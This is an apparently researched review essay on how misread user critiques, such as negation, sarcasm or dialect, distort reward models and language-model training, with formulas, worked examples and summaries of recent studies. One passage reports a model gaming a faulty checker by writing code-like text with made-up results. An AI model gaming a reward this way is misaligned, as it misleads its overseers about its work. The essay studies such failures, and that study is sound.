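RLBFF takes both the target and the polarity from the critique. *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz et al., 2026) uses the reason only to find the target and takes the polarity from the preference label.

Their method addresses a common failure of preference pairs. Suppose a robot should pick up the larger of two cubes, but the larger cube is red in every training example. A reward model can fit all the preferences by favouring red. When the researchers swapped the colours, a model that had learned picking and placing from preferences alone chose the right movement in 60% of picking tests, down from 95%.

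So they added a reason to each preference: "the cube is larger". As in Yang and colleagues' method for comparisons, ψ represents the sentence and φ the movement, each as a list of numbers. The method splits φ into a part that lies along ψ and a remainder:

φ_along = (φ · ψ / ‖ψ‖²) ψ, and φ_rest = φ − φ_along.

In the version that worked better on this task, training makes the part along ψ account for the preference and pushes the remainder to score both movements equally. Ideally, the part along ψ captures size and the remainder captures colour, so colour can't influence the choice.

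With the colours swapped, this raised accuracy from 60% to 82% for picking and from 82% to 94% for placing. Attaching reasons to only a quarter of the preferences still gave 78% for picking. Training the reward model to also predict the reason gave 62%, so the improvement depended on how the method used the reason. The benefit was smaller when the model learned four tasks at once, and accuracy on one of them, pulling, fell from 91% to 86%.

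The method is also unusually tolerant of polarity errors. Replacing ψ with −ψ leaves φ_along unchanged, because the two minus signs in the formula cancel. If the language model represented a negated reason as the exact opposite of the intended one, training would be unaffected. Real sentence representations are seldom exact opposites, so this does not fully protect against misread negation.

Hwang and colleagues replaced the single reason for each task with 16 paraphrases, some of them negated, such as "smaller cube is not picked", and accuracy for picking rose from 82% to 87%. They give no separate results for the negated paraphrases, so the other wordings may have produced the whole improvement.

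All of the reasons were true, and in the cube experiments a single feature decided every preference. Annotators comparing two chatbot answers may give three reasons in a 50-word justification, including one in favour of the answer they rejected. They may also misjudge why they preferred an answer. The method would then tie the preference to the wrong feature, even if the language model interpreted the justification correctly.

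## How do misread critiques change the reward model and the model trained on it?

When a program misreads a critique, the reward model is trained on a wrong label. The harm depends more on which outputs are mislabeled than on how many. Random errors mostly make the reward model separate good answers from bad ones less clearly, but errors that recur with a particular phrasing can make it score the worse answer higher.

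Nobody seems to have compared a model trained on deliberately misread critiques of AI outputs with one trained on correct readings. We can derive much of the effect from the Bradley–Terry formula. The available measurements come mostly from experiments in which researchers reversed preference labels or built faults into automatic checkers, so they apply to critiques only by analogy.

### Random errors

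Suppose people prefer the better of two outputs with probability p = σ(Δ), where Δ is the true margin between their scores. A classifier reverses a fixed share e of the labels, whatever the outputs are. The better output then wins in the training data with probability

q = (1 − e)p + e(1 − p) = e + (1 − 2e)p.

With enough data, the reward model fits q, the preference rate in the misread labels, instead of p, the true rate. It therefore learns a margin of ln(q / (1 − q)). If the true margin is 2, p is 0.88. Flipping 10% of the labels makes q 0.80 and the learned margin about 1.4. The table gives margins calculated with this formula.

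| Labels flipped | True margin 1 | True margin 2 | True margin 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.78 | 1.42 | 2.14 |
| 20% | 0.57 | 0.99 | 1.36 |
| 40% | 0.19 | 0.31 | 0.40 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The reward model still scores the better output higher as long as misread critiques flip fewer than half of the preferences. Large margins shrink the most, because when 10% of preferences are flipped, no learned margin can exceed ln 9, or about 2.2. A disastrous answer therefore scores only somewhat lower than a poor one.

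A developer who knows e can undo the flips on average. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* gives a corrected loss for DPO,

[(1 − e)L − eL′] / (1 − 2e),

where L is the loss with the recorded label and L′ the loss with the label reversed. At 10% flips this is 1.125L − 0.125L′. At 40% it is 3L − 2L′, which also magnifies any chance variation in the data, and at 50% the labels contain no information to recover.

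### Errors that follow the phrasing

Now suppose the classifier's errors depend on how the criticism is worded. People approve of 80% of type A answers, always by writing "no errors", and 60% of type B answers, always by writing plain praise. The classifier reads plain praise and all disapproval correctly, but misreads a share m of the "no errors" remarks as disapproval. If an answer's score is the share of positive labels it gets, A scores 0.8(1 − m) and B scores 0.6, so B scores higher than A when m exceeds 25%.

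At m = 30%, A's score is 0.56. If the two kinds are equally common, the classifier has misread only 12% of all remarks, and its 88% accuracy would look respectable. Flipping 12% of the labels at random would have left A ahead, 0.73 to 0.58.

These numbers are invented, but a misreading rate above 25% is plausible. The classifier in Chen and colleagues' picture game missed 30% to 45% of positive reactions, although nobody counted how many of those denied a fault. The small penalty for negative labels in their method, RESPECT, wouldn't change the threshold, because it rescales both scores in the same way.

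Collecting more critiques that are misread at the same rate makes the reward model more likely to learn the wrong order. With m = 30% and 100 remarks about each kind, A would still come out ahead about 28% of the time by chance. With 10,000 about each, it practically never would, because more data reduces chance variation but doesn't correct the misreading. Rereading 200 of the "no errors" remarks by hand would help more, because it would measure the misreading rate at 30%, give or take 6 points.

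As with the remarks about yellow shapes, skipping doubtful remarks is safer than misreading them, unless the classifier skips too many. If it skipped 30% of the "no errors" remarks, A would score 0.56 / 0.76, or 0.74, and B would overtake A only if it skipped more than 62.5%. If it skipped all of them, only complaints about A would remain, and A would score 0.

This assumes that A and B are answers to the same prompts, such as a terse calculation that people check and a chatty explanation that they enjoy. If "no errors" is how people praise proofreading in general, misreading it would remove the same fraction of approvals from good and bad proofreading. Approval rates of 80% and 20% would become 56% and 14%, so the good answers would still score higher. Many training methods compare only answers to the same prompt, so it wouldn't matter much that proofreading scored lower than poetry.

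### What the policy does with the wrong scores

Training usually balances reward against staying close to the original model. Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, restate the standard result for the best policy under this compromise,

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β),

where π₀ is the original model, r is the reward, and a smaller β lets training move the model further. Suppose the original model writes A and B equally often. With β = 0.05 and correct readings, the formula gives a policy that writes A 98% of the time. With the misread scores of 0.56 and 0.60, it writes A 31% of the time, and with β = 0.01 only 2%.

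In that last case, people's real approval falls from 70% to 60%, but the recorded reward rises from 0.58 to 0.60. A developer who watched only the reward would think training was going well.

Even misreadings too rare to reverse a ranking can bias training. Suppose people approve of 80% of A answers and 80% of B answers, but express approval of A by writing "no errors". If a tenth of those remarks were misread as criticism, A's average reward would be 0.72 and B's 0.80, and training would move the policy towards B though people approve of both equally. *Discretizing Reward Models* (Viswanathan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that popular reward models already score equally correct answers differently. When the question asked for a winner at Wimbledon in 2019, one model gave Novak Djokovic −1.3 and Robert Farah −19.3, though both won titles. Jack Sock, a wrong answer, scored −18.8, slightly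 higher than Farah.

Their remedy is to estimate the uncertainty in each of the reward model's scores and treat scores that can't be reliably separated as ties. In a simulation that mixed a reward for following instructions with a spurious one for style, training on the raw scores improved style but made the model worse at following instructions, and using ties prevented this. Treating 0.56 and 0.60 as a tie would likewise stop training from favouring B, but it wouldn't restore the preference for A. And if the reward model was trained on enough misread remarks, the estimated uncertainty may be too low for the two scores to count as a tie.

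### Experiments with wrong labels

Xu and colleagues measured how wrong labels affect a trained policy. They reversed between 10% and 40% of preference pairs, choosing the pairs by features such as answer length, and trained a small language model, Pythia-1B, on the result. The table shows results for the HH_Golden dataset. Accuracy is how often the trained model ranked clean test pairs correctly. Win rate is how often an LLM judge preferred its answers to those of the model before preference training, with ties counting as half a win.

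| Pairs reversed | DPO accuracy | DPO win rate | Corrected accuracy | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 98.9% | 87.0% | 99.6% | 88.7% |
| 10% | 93.5% | 34.1% | 99.2% | 88.9% |
| 20% | 83.5% | 30.0% | 98.1% | 82.9% |
| 40% | 58.6% | 26.9% | 98.8% | 78.6% |

With 10% of pairs reversed, DPO's accuracy fell five points and its win rate fell 53, which left the model worse than before training. Most of the damage did not show up in the accuracy. The pattern was less clear on a second dataset, UltraFeedback. DPO's win rate there fell from 67% to 56% with 20% of pairs reversed, but it was 64% with 40% reversed, even though accuracy had dropped almost to chance.

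The corrected version uses the lengths of each pair's answers to estimate the probability that the pair was flipped. It worked very well, but length was also one of the features that could decide which pairs the researchers reversed. A misread "no errors" may not be detectable from length or any similar feature of the answers.

Xu and colleagues did not compare these reversals with random ones. In *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Li, Kethireddy and Das (2026) compared random and non-random label flips on simulated robots, using a training method built to filter out random flips. With 40% of labels wrong, a running robot earned 309 points on average when the flips were random, but only 2 when the flips fell on the comparisons the reward model was least sure about.

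However, patterned errors sometimes did less harm than random ones. In a pole-balancing task, a small vision-language model got 46% of its comparisons wrong, yet the controller trained on them scored −201, compared with −2,237 when comparisons were randomly flipped at the same rate. Most of the model's mistakes were between nearly identical images, where a wrong choice does little harm. An error that affects every output equally is also fairly harmless. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), shifting all the ratings in the same way barely changed the reward model's benchmark scores, as expected when only the gaps between outputs' scores matter.

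It also matters whether the error rejects good answers or accepts bad ones. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) trained language models on arithmetic with deliberately faulty checkers. When the checker rejected correct answers written in English, a Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved almost normally. When the checker accepted any answer containing the word "python", the model learned to write code-like text with made-up results. In *Checking the Checkers*, a review of 58 studies of faulty rewards, Gupta and Joshi (2026) report that this model's final accuracy was 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct checker.

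Reading "no errors" as disapproval is a wrongful rejection, and in most of these runs wrongful rejections only delayed learning. That is more reassuring than the calculation for A and B, but a model can switch to Chinese and still get its sums right. If only worse answers draw plain praise, a model has to give worse answers to avoid the misread remarks. Reading sarcasm or a polite complaint as praise is a wrongful acceptance, which can do much more damage if the policy learns to provoke it. Nobody seems to have tested whether a policy can learn this. A policy controls whether the word "python" appears in its answer, but it influences how users phrase their complaints only indirectly.

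For random errors, Gupta and Joshi describe the learning signal as shrinking by a factor of

J = 1 − (share of bad answers accepted) − (share of good answers rejected),

which becomes the 1 − 2e of the flip formula when both shares are e. Some models tolerate a great deal of this. With the rewards flipped for 40% of questions, one Qwen model still reached 72% on a mathematics test, against 76% with correct rewards. A Llama model collapsed at 30%, which J doesn't predict.

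The result in the review closest to a polarity error comes from training a model with LLM judges that grade answers against a list of criteria. Negating the criteria cut the trained model's score from 23.4 to 2.9, while leaving some out did much less harm. Among real reactions to chatbots, the effect of WildReward's 572 corrected labels is still the best evidence that a few systematic errors can matter.

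### Correcting labels with a few clean ones

A correction that uses one error rate for every answer can't rescue A. It raises or stretches all the scores by the same rule, so whichever answer is ahead stays ahead. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CleanRM*, a method from October 2026, instead estimate two rates for each answer x. The first, μ(x), is the chance that approval of that answer gets a negative label, and the second, ν(x), is the chance that disapproval gets a positive one. If the observed share of positive labels is q(x), the true share is

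(q(x) − ν(x)) / (1 − μ(x) − ν(x)).

For A, with μ = 0.3 and ν = 0, this gives 0.56 / 0.7 = 0.8, the correct score. B has no errors to correct, so it stays at 0.6.

The rates are unknown, so CleanRM needs a small set of labels that the developer trusts. A network estimates the two rates from each prompt and answer, and the method uses them to convert the noisy labels into estimates of the true ones. It then compares these estimated labels with the trusted ones using optimal transport, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. A move counts as longer if the labels differ or the answers are dissimilar. Training adjusts the estimated rates to minimize the total distance.

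In the second stage, the reward model trains on a corrected loss. Writing ℓ₁ for the ordinary loss with a positive label and ℓ₀ for the loss with a negative one, the loss for an answer with a positive label is

[(1 − ν)ℓ₁ − μℓ₀] / (1 − μ − ν),

and the formula for a negative label swaps the roles of μ and ν and of the two losses. Pan and colleagues prove that this equals the loss on the true labels on average, provided that the rates are exactly right and that μ + ν is below 1 for every answer. A second theorem gives conditions under which the estimated rates approach the true ones. In particular, the trusted set must contain both approved and disapproved answers similar to each answer in the noisy data.

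They tested the method on three public datasets, keeping 5% of the training labels clean and corrupting the others at rates that depended on the score another reward model gave each answer. The table gives R², the share of the variation in clean test labels that the scores explain. A negative R² means the scores predict those labels worse than giving every answer the average label would.

| Training method | HelpSteer | UltraFeedback | PKU-SafeRLHF |
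|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | −0.187 | 0.383 | 0.652 |
| CleanRM with one rate for all answers | 0.100 | 0.423 | 0.689 |
| Best of 20 other methods | 0.291 | 0.470 | 0.771 |
| CleanRM | 0.343 | 0.483 | 0.803 |

CleanRM also had the lowest squared error on all three datasets, though several other methods had a lower average absolute error. Pan and colleagues then trained policies on the safety rewards. With correction, Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses rose from 66.5% to 79.4% on HarmBench, a set of adversarial prompts. It rose from 28.7% to 51.5% and from 59.5% to 75.0% on two other sets. The judge counted any refusal as safe. The comparison also had no policy trained entirely on clean labels, so we can't tell how much of the damage remained.

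In principle, CleanRM's assumptions cover errors caused by phrasing. The network doesn't take the critique as input, but if people's wording depends on the kind of answer, it can still learn that approval of A often gets a negative label. This requires trusted labels for enough answers of kind A, and those labels must come from people, because a second language model might also misread "no errors". If the classifier misread every "no errors" remark, μ would be 1 for A and no correction could recover A's score.

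Pan and colleagues simulated errors that depended on the quality of the answer, so they didn't test errors that depend on how a critique is worded. A developer who has kept the critiques can also take the easier option of estimating the misreading rate for each phrasing directly.

### Whose criticism gets misread

Wording also varies with the speaker, so a classifier may misread one group more often than another. If it flips a share e of a group's labels, each member of that group counts for 1 − 2e of a vote on average. Suppose 60% of users prefer answer A and 40% prefer B, and the classifier flips 20% of the first group's labels but none of the second's. A then gets 0.6 × 0.8, or 48%, of the recorded preferences, and B wins. B would win at any flip rate above about 17%. This is a calculation with invented numbers, but *Fair-OBNC* (2024) describes the general problem, known as group-dependent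 label noise, in datasets used for other kinds of decisions.

Negation is one possible source of misreadings. In African American English, several negative words in a clause can express a single negation, as in "I ain't doing nothing wrong". *DrawL* (2024) lists more than 30 varieties in which this is common, including Appalachian English, Chicano English and the dialects of south-west England. A satisfied user might write "ain't nothing wrong with it", and a classifier that treated the two negatives as cancelling out would label the comment a complaint.

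The evidence that current models make this mistake is weak. In *Evaluating Large Language Models on conversational African American English*, De Timmerman, Demeester and Lefever (2026) tested whether models could detect five grammatical features, including multiple negation, in recorded interviews. Gemini 2.5 Flash had an average F1 score of 0.91 with reasoning and 0.69 without it. That gap is worrying for inexpensive classifiers that answer without reasoning. But only 12 of the 500 turns contained multiple negation, and a model can understand a sentence without identifying its grammatical features. The study also didn't test whether models could tell if a speaker approved of something.

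Sarcastic critiques may also be misread more often for some groups of speakers than for others. On a benchmark described in *Large Language Models for Subjective Language Understanding* (2025), models trained on varieties such as British English did worse on varieties such as Indian English, especially at detecting sarcasm. The benchmark didn't use criticism of AI outputs, and nobody seems to have measured how often feedback classifiers misread critiques from different groups of speakers.

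Cleaning the labels can make the imbalance worse. *When Preferences Diverge* (2025), which concerns image generators, points out that an annotator's mistake and a minority's real preference can look the same in the data. A method that discards labels because they disagree with the majority will discard some of both. CleanRM's trusted labels could avoid this, but only if the people who supply them include the speakers the classifier misreads.

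## Does training on the text of the critique avoid the problem?

Training on the text of a critique preserves more of what the person wrote than a reward does, but a model that misreads the critique will revise its answer wrongly and then learn from that revision. The harm depends largely on whether anything checks the revision before training.

Most of the evidence comes from critiques generated by models or simple rules. Two studies used remarks by real chatbot users, with conflicting results on whether training on the text helps.

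### Learning from revisions

*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos et al., 2023) describes an early method of this kind, called imitation learning from language feedback (ILF). People wrote feedback on a model's summaries of Reddit posts. A model then used the post, summary and feedback to write several revisions. A language model helped to pick the revision that best incorporated the feedback, and the researchers trained the summarizer to produce that revision from the post alone. If "isn't wrong" were misread as "wrong" during both revision and selection, no later step would catch the mistake.

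Critique-GRPO, a method that Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present in *Advancing LLM Reasoning with Natural Language and Numerical Feedback*, adds a check. It builds on GRPO, which compares each attempt with its group's average, so the model learns nothing from a question if every attempt fails. Critique-GRPO uses critiques to rescue these questions:

1. The model attempts a question, usually in mathematics, several times. Correct attempts get a reward of 1 and wrong ones 0.
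2. If every attempt is wrong, the model reads a critique of each one and revises it.
3. The method scores the revisions and adds a few to the group, choosing correct ones if there are any.
4. Training compares every reward with the new average.

With seven failed attempts and one correct revision, the average reward is 1/8. Subtracting it gives the revision 7/8 and each failure −1/8. If the model had misread the critique and produced another wrong answer, all eight rewards would be 0, so the misreading would waste a revision without teaching the model anything false. This protection requires an answer key, which doesn't exist for a criticism like "too long". It is also weaker when a model writes the critiques, because the critique's verdict then also determines the reward.

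No person wrote any of these critiques. The simplest is a fixed sentence saying the solution is incorrect. A second version adds the right answer, and the most detailed is a step-by-step assessment by a model such as GPT-4o. Zhang and colleagues tried all three on the 29% of training questions that a Qwen2.5-7B model still failed after ordinary reinforcement learning. With the fixed sentence, the model corrected its answers to 7% of those questions, and adding the right answer made no difference. With step-by-step critiques it corrected 55%, though only 60% of those critiques counted as valid.

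The benefit was smaller after training. Average accuracy on eight benchmarks was 42.7% with the best method that used only numbers, 44.6% with the fixed sentence and 47.1% with step-by-step critiques. The fixed sentence contains no more information than a reward of 0, so nearly half of the gain seems to come from the extra attempt and other changes to the training rather than the content of the critiques.

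### Two signals from one reply

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) train a personal assistant while people use it. They have no answer key for a user's requests, so they rely on the user's next message. A judge model produces a score, and sometimes a hint, from each response and the user's reply to it.

The judge scores a response by voting 1 for good, −1 for bad or 0 for unclear. If it votes several times, the majority decides. Under its prompt, thanks and moving on count as good, while corrections, repeated requests and requests for changes count as bad. It may not treat a change request as a neutral new instruction. The judge doesn't see what the user originally asked for, so it can't tell that "it should be vegan" is a new requirement. Since each prompt has only one response, there is no group average to subtract. A vote of −1 lowers the probability of every token in the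 response.

Repeated votes reduce random errors. If each vote had an independent 20% chance of being wrong, a majority of three would be wrong about 10% of the time. But a judge that tends to read "no errors" as a complaint will probably do so in all three votes.

The hint comes from a separate prompt, which asks whether the reply contains information that could have improved the response. If it does, the judge writes a hint of one to three sentences, such as "Keep the second example short." The method adds the hint to the original prompt and has the model rescore the response it already wrote. At each position, training considers the four tokens that the model found most likely without the hint. The signal for token v is

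A(v) = w(v) · clip(log π(v | prompt + hint) − log π(v | prompt), −1, 1),

where both probabilities also depend on the response so far, w(v) is the token's share of the four tokens' probability, and "clip" keeps the difference between −1 and 1. Training raises the probability of tokens that the hint makes more likely and lowers the others. It adds this signal to the one from the vote, with equal weight.

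A good hint can target a specific fault, which the vote can't. "Keep the second example short" should barely change the probabilities in the first example, so training on the hint mostly leaves that example unchanged. But if the judge misreads the scope of the negation in "the second example isn't wrong, just too long" and writes "Correct the error in the second example," the model may become less confident in the digits of a correct calculation. If the hint lowers a digit's probability from 60% to 20%, the log difference is −1.1, which the clip turns into −1, and training pushes the model away from the right digit.

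The table shows how some replies could go wrong. The effects follow from the judge's instructions, and the researchers did not test these replies.

| User's reply | Possible vote | Possible hint |
|---|---|---|
| "Nothing wrong here" | −1 if the judge misses the negation, which penalizes a good response | A fix for a fault that doesn't exist |
| "Great, but could you make it shorter?" | −1, because it requests a change | "Be more concise", with no indication of how far this should apply |
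| "Thanks for trying, I'll look it up myself" | 1, because it contains thanks | Probably none |
| "The second example isn't wrong, just too long" | −1 for all the examples | "Correct the error in the second example" |

The clip limits how much a bad hint can change the model, but the change can still be in the wrong direction. The researchers also have the judge write up to three hints, then use the one that changes the model's likely tokens least. This made training more stable, but a hint that misses the complaint might change those tokens least and so be chosen.

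Wang and colleagues counted how many sessions the assistant needed before its opening response met a user's preferences three times in a row. With one model serving three users, it needed about 10 sessions with votes and hints together, 14 with votes alone and 30 with hints alone. Hints are scarcer because many replies contain no correction. Choosing hints well also mattered. In a test with a larger model, votes plus randomly chosen hints took 16.1 sessions, no better than the 15.8 for votes alone.

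A language model simulated all the users, playing a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a simple preference such as friendlier comments. It was prompted to ask for changes in plain, general terms, so the judge probably saw little sarcasm or negated criticism. That may explain why a 4-billion-parameter judge was good enough and an 8-billion-parameter one made little difference. The researchers warn that misleading corrections from real users could poison the model unless developers filter the data better.

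### Acting on feedback

A model that reads a critique correctly may still fail to fix its answer. In *Feedback Friction*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models up to ten chances to correct wrong answers. After each failure, GPT-4.1 mini wrote feedback based on the correct answer and, where available, a full solution. A filter hid the final answer from the model before it tried again.

Detailed feedback helped a lot. With it, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, 26.7 points higher than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. But all the models levelled off below the accuracy they would have reached by using all the feedback. Even the best fell short by 15 to 25 points on AIME and by 3 to 8 points on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. On multiple-choice questions, models often kept returning to the same one or two wrong options.

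Jiang and colleagues had another model, o4-mini, classify the problems that two versions of Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the test and version, o4-mini attributed 62.8% to 100% of these failures to Claude not using clear and accurate feedback. People who checked a sample of the classifications agreed with 96% of them. The researchers found no link between a model's initial confidence and its final accuracy. Two of the models did better when they had to generate 25 answers and discard any they had already tried, but this didn't close the gap.

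Some of these failures aren't misreadings, because a model can understand that its third step is wrong and still be unable to fix it. AIME 2024 has only 30 problems, and the models date from early 2025, so the exact gaps are weak evidence about current models. The result still matters for training on revisions, because a developer without an answer key could easily train on a revision that repeats the original fault.

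Models can learn to use feedback better. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning* (Cook, Antognini and colleagues, 2026), a student model solves mathematics problems in conversation with a teacher model that has the answer. The student gets a reward only if it reaches a correct solution within four turns. Gemma 3 12B trained this way kept improving over conversations of up to ten turns and also made better use of feedback on programming problems.

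The researchers then tested it on mathematics problems that a simulated user revealed piece by piece. Accuracy rose from 62.7% to 69.9%, while ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers reached only 63.7%. On the same benchmark, a version first trained on examples of useful questions was more than five times as likely as the original model to ask for clarification. Again, no people took part, and every problem had a definite answer. The training rewards a student for getting the problem right, so the gains are good evidence that it used the teacher's words, but they don't show whether it could interpret a vague complaint about tone.

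### The dispute over users' words

Liu and colleagues used real complaints from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat. GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each request that had drawn a complaint. It was given the original answer and the complaint when writing the informed answer, and only the request when writing the other.

A reward model compared the informed answers with fresh attempts by the model that wrote them. Given only the original request, it preferred the informed answer in 19% of LMSYS cases and 9% of WildChat cases. When it was also given the complaint, the figures rose to 48% and 44%. So the informed answers did respond to the complaints, but not well enough to beat the fresh attempts.

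The researchers then trained two small models on each kind of answer. The table compares the models' scores on MT-Bench, which has short questions written for the test, and WildBench, whose questions come from real users and are about five times as long.

| Chats and model trained | MT-Bench, from scratch | MT-Bench, informed | WildBench, from scratch | WildBench, informed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
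| LMSYS, Vicuna 7B | 6.53 | 6.68 | 28.7 | 24.5 |
| LMSYS, Mistral 7B | 5.87 | 5.86 | 49.0 | 41.5 |
| WildChat, Vicuna 7B | 6.38 | 6.86 | 28.0 | 23.4 |
| WildChat, Mistral 7B | 5.77 | 6.32 | 51.7 | 31.8 |

The informed answers gave better results in three of the four MT-Bench comparisons and worse results in all four on WildBench. Vicuna's WildBench score fell below the 26.0 it had before training.

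One explanation Liu and colleagues give is that WildBench requests are already clear, so a model that has learned to guess at unstated wishes follows those requests less closely. This is plausible because the model learns to produce the answer informed by the complaint from the original request alone. If one user wanted vegan pasta, the model can learn to give vegan pasta to everyone who makes the same request. C3PO avoids this by also training on cases where the feedback doesn't apply, but Liu and colleagues included no such cases.

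The automatic classifier that picked out the complaints was also often wrong, so many of the "informed" answers may have responded to messages that weren't complaints. The experiment is therefore a fair test of what a developer would get from raw chat logs, but it doesn't reliably show how useful a genuine complaint is.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues argue that the evaluation was at fault. They used 1,000 real complaints, after filtering out those that seemed to apply to only one user, and had two models revise the original answers with and without seeing the complaint. A judge that could see the complaint then decided whether each revision had resolved it. Gemini 3 Flash, the larger model, succeeded in 89% of revisions when it saw the complaint and 70% when it didn't. For Qwen3-8B, the figures were 53% and 26%.

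They then asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which of the two revisions was better. In 215 cases, only Gemini 3 Flash's informed revision had resolved the complaint, but the judge chose it just 34% of the time. If LLM judges overlook such improvements, earlier studies may have underestimated the value of users' written criticism.

However, the judge couldn't see the complaint. Its prompt contains the conversation up to the request, the two revisions, and an instruction to choose the one that better meets the user's needs. If the user went on to complain about a missing detail, the judge has to infer that the detail matters. Its 34% partly measures how hard users' needs are to guess, which supports the claim that feedback contains information models lack. It is weaker evidence that the judge would choose badly if it were told what the user wanted. Liu and colleagues had already shown the complaint to their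 reward model, and the informed answers still narrowly lost.

The judge's verdicts on whether a revision resolved a complaint are also unreliable. When people checked 63 of these verdicts on real data, their agreement with the judge had a kappa of only 0.24. The kappa may have been lowered because one verdict was much more common than the other, but agreement on the less common verdict would still be poor. For example, if the judge and the people each called 80% of revisions successful, a kappa of 0.24 would mean that they agreed 76% of the time, but that people confirmed only 39% of the judge's "not resolved" verdicts.

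The 215 cases depend on those verdicts, because each case required the uninformed revision to be judged a failure. If errors in the two verdicts were independent, the informed revision would actually have been the only successful one in about a third of the cases. An ideal judge that guessed between equally good revisions would still have chosen the informed one about 62% of the time. Wrong verdicts could therefore explain part of the shortfall, but probably not all.

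The 89% and 70% figures have the same weakness. Random judging errors would make the gap between them look smaller than it is, while a judge that credited any revision mentioning the complaint would make it look larger. We can't tell which happened because Don-Yehiya and colleagues don't report human agreement separately for informed and uninformed revisions.

Their experiment with artificial errors is more convincing. They had a model insert one mistake into each of 500 good answers, in four different ways, and write short user complaints about the mistakes. For example, it changed a condition in some code from "True" to "False". Here the judge's verdicts on whether a revision fixed the mistake agreed well with people's (kappa 0.81). Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the mistakes without feedback, 89.7% with a complaint like "Nope", 92.8% when the complaint only pointed out the problem, and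 95.6% when it explained the fix, so the content of the complaint mattered.

The judge also did badly on these answers, even though it didn't need to know a user's wishes to recognize a mistake. When only Gemini 3 Flash's informed revision had fixed the problem, the judge chose that revision in 54.6% of cases and the one that was still wrong in 39%. Judges did worse on mistakes that models struggled to fix without help, and showed signs of favouring stylistic polish.

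The two studies support a narrower claim than either side makes, which is that a specific and correct complaint helps a model fix an answer, though an LLM judge may miss the improvement. Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained no models, so they haven't shown that learning from such revisions would improve answers to new requests. GPT-4 graded both benchmarks in Liu and colleagues' training experiments, so biased judging might have lowered the scores, but that bias can't easily explain why GPT-4 preferred the informed models on one benchmark and not on the other.

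### Checking a reading

The most direct check is to restate the critique to its writer, for example by asking, "You want the second example shorter, with the same content. Is that right?" None of the experiments with real users' complaints did this, because the researchers had only old chat logs. The judge that checked revisions for Don-Yehiya and colleagues already had to summarize in one sentence what the user wanted changed, so showing users that sentence would take little extra work. Corrections of this kind helped in Wojtowicz and colleagues' experiments, although participants wrote no critiques.

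People would soon tire of confirming every remark, so a system should ask only when the possible readings would lead to different revisions. The social meta-learning results suggest that models can learn to ask more questions, but Cook and colleagues tested for missing information rather than misunderstood criticism, so the results don't show that the questions would reveal misreadings.

If the user has left, the program can abstain. OpenClaw-RL can do this by voting 0 or writing no hint. Skipping a remark is usually safer than misreading it, but Wang and colleagues don't report how often their judge abstained or whether it abstained on the right replies. Mixtral gave almost uniform confidence ratings to chat remarks, which suggests that a model's own confidence may be a poor guide to when to abstain. Agreement between several models was more informative for remarks about a robot's route.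 Comparing OpenClaw-RL's two signals could provide another warning with little extra computation. If the vote is 1 but the hint describes a serious fault, at least one of them is probably wrong.

Developers also need to know which phrasings cause errors, and they can find out by testing pairs of critiques that differ by one word. Don-Yehiya and colleagues made small changes to answers so that they knew exactly what was wrong, and the same approach would work on critiques. With OpenClaw-RL, changing "is wrong" to "isn't wrong" in a remark about the same answer should flip the vote and make the hint disappear. Changing "shorten the second example" to "shorten the third example" would test whether the system identifies the right target.

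The program should get credit for a pair only if it reads both remarks correctly. A program that labels everything negative would be correct on half of the remarks in the "wrong" and "isn't wrong" pairs, but would get no pairs right. A hundred pairs for each kind of phrasing would be enough to find large problems. If the program got 95 of them right, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 89% to 98%.

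When the training uses revisions, the test should include them too, because a model can read a critique correctly and still fail to act on it. Revisions are easier to check with one-word pairs than in most of the experiments above. After "the second total is wrong", the total should change to the right number, and after "the second total isn't wrong", it should stay the same. A few lines of code can check both, without an LLM judge deciding which revision is better.
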